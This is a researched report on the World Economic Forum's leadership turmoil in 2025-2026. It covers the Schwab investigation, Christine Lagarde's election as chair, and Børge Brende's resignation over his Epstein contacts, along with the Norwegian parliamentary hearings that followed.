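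Brende's formal role is much better documented. The World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) lists Brabeck as interim chair and states that Brende and the Managing Board manage the organisation. Brende's main task was to keep the Forum's corporate partners. Their membership and partnership payments had brought in 271 million Swiss francs in the last financial year, more than 60% of the Forum's revenue. Bloomberg reported that none of the roughly 900 partners had cut funding by late May. According to a second Financial Times article, republished by Swissinfo as *The Davos set in decline*, Brende was travelling constantly in Europe and Latin America that autumn, while Fink worked to bring prominent Americans to Davos.

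### What the investigators found

In July, before the investigation was finished, Fortune (2025) reported leaked findings that Schwab had billed the Forum for more than $1 million in questionable expenses. On 15 August, the World Economic Forum (2025) announced that there was "no evidence of material wrongdoing" by Schwab and no evidence of any misconduct by his wife. It attributed "minor irregularities" to blurred lines between the couple's personal contributions and the Forum's work, and expressed regret that some employees felt they had not been treated well.

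Brabeck stepped down the same day, and the board chose Fink and André Hoffmann, vice-chairman of the drug company Roche, as interim co-chairs. The Financial Times reported that Brabeck cited a toxic work environment in a letter to the trustees and Brende, but the newspaper did not say whom he blamed.

The Forum has never published Homburger's 37-page report, but the Financial Times saw parts of it. The investigators searched more than 100,000 emails and questioned 59 current and former staff. They went through 45,000 expense entries for the Schwabs and found just under 5,000 Swiss francs of private costs wrongly billed over 13 years, though they could not rule out more. They did not substantiate the claims about harassment, age discrimination or the treatment of staff. Some people close to the Forum still thought the report was damaging, because it showed how little oversight Schwab had.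 For example, he had considered moving the headquarters to Dubai without telling most of the board.

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents that were much harsher. According to Statement's summary of the article, *Klaus Schwab Wants to Force His Way Back into the World Economic Forum*, the lawyers had told the board between June and August 2025 about systemic bullying, discrimination linked to pregnancy and age, and a pattern of spending Forum money on a lavish lifestyle. NeoFeed's summary adds that Schwab asked for some of the most important findings to stay secret and that some trustees disagreed.

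The two newspapers contradict each other on harassment and discrimination. They may have seen documents from different stages of the investigation, but the Forum would have to publish the report to settle the matter.

The two accounts also judge some similar facts differently. Both report that Schwab worried in 2017 that Brexit supporters would exploit a better ranking for Britain. According to the Financial Times, a new method would have moved Britain from seventh to second and put India 77th instead of 40th, so Schwab kept the old method and explained the change in an annex. The investigators treated this as a matter of procedure. The Journal presents it as interference and gives, as another example, a claim that in 2022 Schwab showed an unpublished draft to a senior official in a South-East Asian country whose ranking had fallen, then delayed the report, which never appeared.

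Schwab has denied the allegations throughout and says the investigation cleared him. His settlement with the Forum included a pension payment of about $7 million, according to the Journal, and he agreed in return to take no active role there again.

### Schwab's return campaign and Lagarde's election

The Journal also reported that Schwab, now 88, had written to trustees asking for an advisory role, access to offices and a say in choosing future leaders. He wanted the Forum to pay at least half of his private legal costs and threatened to sue board members, whom he accused of using money and advisers to damage his life's work. The Forum responded that it had held successful meetings that year and was concentrating on its work.

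Fink and Hoffmann dropped the word "interim" from their titles in February 2026, the month Brende resigned over his contacts with Jeffrey Epstein. Schütz's August article in Bilanz, *WEF* (2026), describes a plan by the six-member Governing Board, the inner circle of trustees, to shrink the full board of 28 and leave it mainly to corporate executives. Most trustees had taken no part in the campaign against Schwab, Schütz writes, but at a meeting on 29 June a majority blocked the plan and backed Lagarde for the chair.

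The board met again in August. Rennolds (2026), citing the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, reported that Lagarde was "ready to serve". But Bloomberg's *Lagarde Is Still Being Pursued by the WEF for Its Top Job* cites a source who said Lagarde wanted to be sure that the Forum had fully resolved its tensions with Schwab. In October she announced that she would leave the ECB on 7 February 2027, almost nine months early.

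On 4 December 2026 the trustees voted unanimously to offer Christine Lagarde the position of Chair, as Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026) reported from the Forum's announcement. She is due to start in the second half of March 2027, and Fink and Hoffmann will stay until then. Lagarde said she planned to accept once the ECB's ethics committee had reviewed the offer, according to Geo News' *Christine Lagarde elected as next World Economic Forum chair* (2026). Prokerala's *World Economic Forum board names Christine Lagarde as new chief* adds that the bank's governing council must also approve.

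Some reports gave Lagarde the wrong title. The headline of The Brussels Times' *Christine Lagarde elected president of World Economic Forum* (2026) calls her president, but the article says she was honoured to be elected chair. Morningstar's *World Economic Forum Offers Chair Job to Christine Lagarde* (2026) agrees with Xinhua that the trustees offered her the chair. Brende held a separate post, which Alois Zwinggi took over in February as interim president and CEO, according to the World Economic Forum's *Press Statement from Co-Chairs André Hoffmann and Larry Fink* (2026). Lagarde will therefore succeed Schwab, not Brende, about two months later than Schwab had planned.

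## Why did Brende resign in 2026, and what has followed?

Brende resigned as the Forum's president and chief executive on 26 February 2026, four weeks after the US Justice Department released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In November 2025 he had told a newspaper that he had nothing to do with Epstein, which he now admits was untrue. No prosecutor is known to have accused him of a crime. The disputes are about how much he knew of Epstein's past, whether he told the Forum about the contacts, and what responsibility he had for Norwegian grants to the Forum and to a think tank that Epstein also funded.

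### The denial and the files

Aftenposten asked Brende about Epstein roughly two months before the January 2026 Davos meeting, and he said he had "nothing to do with Epstein". Epstein, a rich American with many contacts in politics and business, had been convicted in 2008 of soliciting a minor for prostitution. He killed himself in jail in 2019, after a second arrest.

On 30 January 2026 the Justice Department released more than three million pages of records. The Signal's *World Economic Forum chief resigns amid Epstein controversy* (2026) reports that the records showed Brende and Epstein corresponding in 2018 and 2019 and arranging to meet at Epstein's New York home in June 2019. Aftenposten later reported that Brende went there after signing the Forum's partnership agreement with the United Nations. Particle News' *WEF orders independent review of CEO Borge Brende's Epstein contacts*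 reports that their contact lasted until shortly before Epstein's arrest that July.

Brende now gave a different account, reported by Reuters and republished in Cyprus Mail's *World Economic Forum investigates its CEO over Epstein links* (2026). He said he had first met Epstein in 2018 at a dinner in New York, at the invitation of Terje Rød-Larsen, the Norwegian diplomat who then ran the International Peace Institute (IPI). He said he attended two similar dinners in 2019, with diplomats and business leaders also present, and that his only other contact with Epstein was "a few emails and SMS messages".

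The files support Brende's account of how many dinners he attended. According to Vartdal and Hammersvik's 2026 report for the broadcaster NRK, *Hadde ingen kontakt med ham som utenriksminister*, one photograph shows him in Epstein's flat with Rød-Larsen and Steve Bannon, a former strategist to Donald Trump. The photograph fits his description of dinners with other guests. His claim of "a few" messages is harder to defend, because the business site E24 reported 120. Kiprinform's *Borge Brende resigns as World Economic Forum president and CEO amid scrutiny* describes their tone as friendly and quotes Brende calling Epstein a "brilliant host".

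### What he knew about Epstein

In the same statement, Brende said he had been "completely unaware of Epstein's past and criminal activities". He said he would have declined Rød-Larsen's invitation if he had known, and that he regretted not looking into Epstein more thoroughly first.

The main evidence against this is a report by the Norwegian channel TV 2 that Epstein sent Brende a link about his own sentence and Brende replied with a thumbs-up symbol. Newser's *World Economic Forum Chief Resigns Amid Epstein Scrutiny*, citing the Times, describes what is probably the same exchange. In that version, Epstein's message mentioned a lawyer's letter that played down the scope of the case behind his 2008 conviction. Brende said he had been unaware of the link and had never opened it.

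People often acknowledge messages without reading what is attached, so the symbol does not prove that Brende knew, but it does show that Epstein had sent him the information. Brende says they first met at the 2018 dinner, so the message presumably came later. If so, it does not contradict his account of accepting the first invitation. It matters more for the 2019 dinners, because if it came before them, Brende already had a reason to check who his host was.

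Brende could also have found out about Epstein's conviction on his own. It was ten years old when they met, and Brende ran an organisation whose business was deciding whom to bring together. "I should have looked into it", he told the Storting in September, and he accepted responsibility for not doing so.

### The message about Davos and the United Nations

One exchange caused trouble for both Brende and the Forum. In September 2018 he wrote that he hoped to see Epstein during his next stay in Davos. According to The Sociable, Epstein replied, "davos can really replace the UN. cyber, crypto, genetics… intl coordination". Epstein compared this with his time at the Trilateral Commission, a private discussion group for politicians, business leaders and academics, and added that the issues now included "distributed trust" and the "internet fallout".

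Some accounts credit Brende with the idea that the Forum might replace the UN, but ABC News (2026) also identifies Epstein as the writer of those words. Brende's critics objected to his response. Guri Melby, leader of Norway's Liberal Party, called the communications "grotesque" and said Brende had known exactly who Epstein was and was still "eagerly nodding to his visions of global power". Brende denies having known anything about Epstein's crimes.

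Erna Solberg, who had made Brende foreign minister, called the contact obviously unwise. She also said the Conservative Party did not share the idea that the Forum could replace the UN. TV 2 reported that the UN also rejected the idea.

The exchange was made more awkward by its timing, because nine months later Brende signed the agreement with the UN that hundreds of civil society groups opposed as a corporate takeover. No known evidence connects Epstein with the drafting of that agreement, and its text keeps the UN as a partner. The division of labour Brende proposed in his 2025 New York Times article would reduce the UN's role without abolishing it.

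Brende told the business daily Dagens Næringsliv that he had kept quiet about Epstein because he felt great discomfort at the association and feared the contact would be "portrayed as something other than what it was".

### The external review and the resignation

The Forum announced an independent review of the contacts on 5 February. It said Brende fully supported the review and had asked for it himself, Cyprus Mail reported. He stayed in his post during the review, but the Forum kept him out of the process, according to Particle News.

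Outside lawyers finished the work within three weeks. The co-chairs, Fink and Hoffmann, said the lawyers had found "no additional concerns beyond what has been previously disclosed", according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *World Economic Forum head to resign over Epstein ties* (2026).

This helps Brende in that the lawyers apparently found nothing worse than the public already knew. But the sentence contains no judgement on the dinners and messages, the false answer to Aftenposten, or whether he should have known about the conviction, so it is neither an exoneration nor a finding against him. Hajdari notes in *Davos forum chief Brende steps down after WEF probes Epstein links* that appearing in the Epstein files does not in itself imply wrongdoing.

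Brende announced his resignation the same day. He said he had decided "after careful consideration" and that it was the right moment for the Forum to "continue its important work without distractions". He did not mention Epstein. Fink and Hoffmann thanked him for his "dedication and leadership" during a period of reform and said they respected his decision. None of the three said in these statements that the trustees had asked him to go, although the Associated Press wrote that he had faced pressure.

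Brende was more direct at the Storting in September, where he said that he had failed to check who Epstein was, that he took responsibility for this, and that it was why he had left the Forum. The two explanations are compatible, because a chief executive whose contacts have become the main news about his organisation is a distraction whatever a review concludes. The false denial had also made his later assurances harder to accept.

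Zwinggi ran the Forum while the board looked for a permanent successor. Semafor noted that Brende was the second head of the Forum, after Klaus Schwab, to leave because of a scandal. It also thought his departure would make it easier for Fink to shape the organisation his own way.

### Did he tell the Forum in 2019?

Brende says he told the Forum about his contacts with Epstein when American authorities arrested Epstein in 2019. If so, the Forum had known for more than six years, and Brende misled the public in November 2025 but not his employer.

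Schwab, who was executive chairman in 2019, rejects this. He said in February 2026 that nobody had ever told him, orally or in writing, of any facts or concerns about Brende's relationship with Epstein. He was considering legal action. His spokesman told the Norwegian press that Schwab would never have tolerated such contact.

Both men could be telling the truth if Brende told someone else at the Forum. That would not explain why the chairman did not hear of it, since a president would normally report something so damaging to him. Neither man is a neutral witness. Brende's claim makes him look more open than his answer to Aftenposten did. Schwab had left the previous year after a bitter conflict with the trustees, while Brende stayed on as chief executive. Schwab's own reputation could also suffer if the Forum had known and done nothing.

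A dated message or an independent witness could show which version is true. The co-chairs mentioned neither when they summarised the review, and they did not say which version the lawyers believed. No outcome of Schwab's threatened legal action is known.

### The apology in the Storting

On 30 September 2026 Brende appeared before the Storting's control committee, which scrutinises the government. The committee had set aside 17 hours and 15 minutes over two days to examine "control and culture in the foreign service", according to *Forsvarer utskjelt Epstein-høring* (Kristiansen, 2026). It called many witnesses, including the politicians who had led the foreign and aid ministries over the past 20 years. Among them was Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre, a former foreign minister.

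The hearings focused mainly on Norway's long financial support for the IPI (Norway's News in English, *'Epstein hearings' put Norway's foreign ministry on trial*, 2026). Rød-Larsen had close ties to Epstein, who helped fund the institute. Members also wanted to know whether friendships among diplomats and politicians had weakened the ministry's controls.

Brende began by apologising "for not being honest straight away" and acknowledged that he had given Aftenposten an untrue answer. *Børge Brende om Epstein* (Piene and Batalden, 2026) reports both the apology and his explanation that he had probably been afraid people would read more into the contact than there was, and that the story would hurt the Forum just before Davos. His explanation means that he knew he had met Epstein and chose to say otherwise.

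He also told the committee, "I had no contact with him as foreign minister." The newspaper Adresseavisen had revealed that Epstein wanted to meet him while he was in office. Both can be true, since Epstein could have wanted a meeting that never took place. The known messages and dinners date from 2018 and 2019, after Brende left the government in October 2017. His apology is a reason to look for documents rather than rely on his word alone, but none of the published messages contradicts him on this point.

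### The grants to the IPI

Brende's responsibility for the IPI money is clearer, because the grants came from his own ministry. In 2015 a report criticised the institute for measuring its results poorly, making overambitious plans and disclosing too little about its finances. Norway then cut its support from 11.8 million kroner in 2015 to 5.8 million in 2016.

Brende told the committee that the ministry had "tightened up considerably" because of the weaknesses in the report. The figures support this. He also accepted responsibility for the highest grant. Vartdal and Hammersvik do not say which year he meant, so it is unclear whether this was the 11.8 million of 2015.

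The 2015 criticisms were about management, and the cut does not show that anyone in the ministry was worried about Epstein. The grants also do not show that Epstein influenced Brende, who says he first met Epstein in 2018. The committee questioned other ministers too because they had also supported the institute.

### The 70 million kroner for the Forum

The sharpest exchange was about money for the Forum. The newspaper Finansavisen had reported that the Forum received 70 million kroner from Norway "under Brende's leadership". Taken literally, this means October 2017 to February 2026, when he led the Forum, not his time as a minister. But according to Vartdal and Hammersvik, Norway had made the agreement behind the support while he was foreign minister. They give no dates for the individual payments.

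Brende sat in the government when it made the agreement, and he then ran the Forum, which received the money. He had also been a managing director of the Forum before he became foreign minister, so committee leader Per-Willy Amundsen, of the right-wing Progress Party, asked whether Brende should have declared a conflict of interest.

Brende said he had not awarded the money. "But your government did", Amundsen interrupted. Brende replied that another ministry, for which he was not responsible, had apparently given money to a secretariat under the Forum. He said he had not heard of it at the time and the cabinet had never discussed it. He said he understood that it might be tempting to pin the matter on him, "but I was never part of that process". When he complained of an insinuation that he had tried to arrange the payments, Amundsen said nobody was insinuating that.

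A minister must stand aside from any case in which he has a personal interest, but if Brende's account is right, this case never reached him. A list of the payments by year and ministry would make his answer easy to check. It would also show whether the 70 million kroner includes any grants from the foreign ministry, which gave money to the Forum while he was minister. Even if all the money came from elsewhere, his move from the government to the Forum within a few years of the arrangement's start would explain why the committee asked.

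Opinions on the hearing were divided. NRK commentator Nyhus (2026), in *Tannlaus Epstein-høyring*, called it toothless and a predictable anticlimax. Former aid minister Erik Solheim, himself a witness, feared it would frighten diplomats and lead to "more bureaucracy, less peace". Law professor Eirik Holmøyvik told Kristiansen that it was easy to understand why the committee wanted to show it could act. Committee member Jonas Andersen Sayed of the Christian Democrats said the purpose was to restore confidence, and that waiting until 2028, when a separate commission is due to report, would take too long.

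### His pay, a lost committee seat and the commission

Another inquiry, not directly connected with Epstein, concerns Brende's pay. On 3 February 2026 Dagens Næringsliv reported that the Swiss authorities were looking into his salary of about 19 million kroner, 3 million more than the year before. The Forum is a tax-exempt non-profit foundation, and excessive payments to such a foundation's managers may break Swiss law, but a large salary alone does not prove a breach.

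Swiss foundations have had to disclose what they pay their boards and managers since 1 January 2023, according to *Merkblatt Offenlegung von Vergütungen an Stiftungsrat und Geschäftsleitung* (2024), a fact sheet from the Eidgenössische Stiftungsaufsicht, the federal supervisor of foundations. The rule gives the supervisor figures to examine but does not cap pay. No outcome of the inquiry into Brende's pay is known.

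In September 2026, Norwegian media reported that Brende was no longer on the strategic committee of the Paris School of International Affairs, part of Sciences Po university. ABC Nyheter's *Børge Brende ute av komité på prestisjetungt universitet* (2026) presented this as the loss of another international position. The school said Brende had sat on the committee as president of the Forum and left it when he left that job, which would make his departure a consequence of his resignation rather than a separate judgement on his conduct.

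The broadest investigation is still under way. In March 2026 the Storting agreed to set up an independent commission, led by Amund Djuve, on Norwegian connections with Epstein. Skipperø (2026), in *Nå skal Norges relasjoner til Epstein granskes*, lists its main questions:

- who in Norway had contact with Epstein;
- whether such ties influenced Norwegian policy, foreign aid or campaigns for international posts;
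- what ties the state had with funds, groups and other bodies;
- how the foreign ministry worked, and whether its rules and controls were good enough.

The commission will look back at least as far as the work on the Oslo agreement between Israel and the Palestinians in 1993, so it covers all of Brende's years as foreign minister, including the grants to the IPI. It has also invited the public to submit information, anonymously if they wish.

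Økokrim, the Norwegian police unit for economic crime, is conducting separate investigations. Skipperø names three people in these cases: Rød-Larsen; his wife, the former diplomat Mona Juul; and the former prime minister Thorbjørn Jagland. Brende is not among them, and no court has convicted any of the three in these cases. The commission may publish interim reports, but its final report is not due until 31 January 2028, a deadline that Euronews' *Norwegian ministers grilled in parliament over ties to convicted sex offender Epstein* (2026) also gives.
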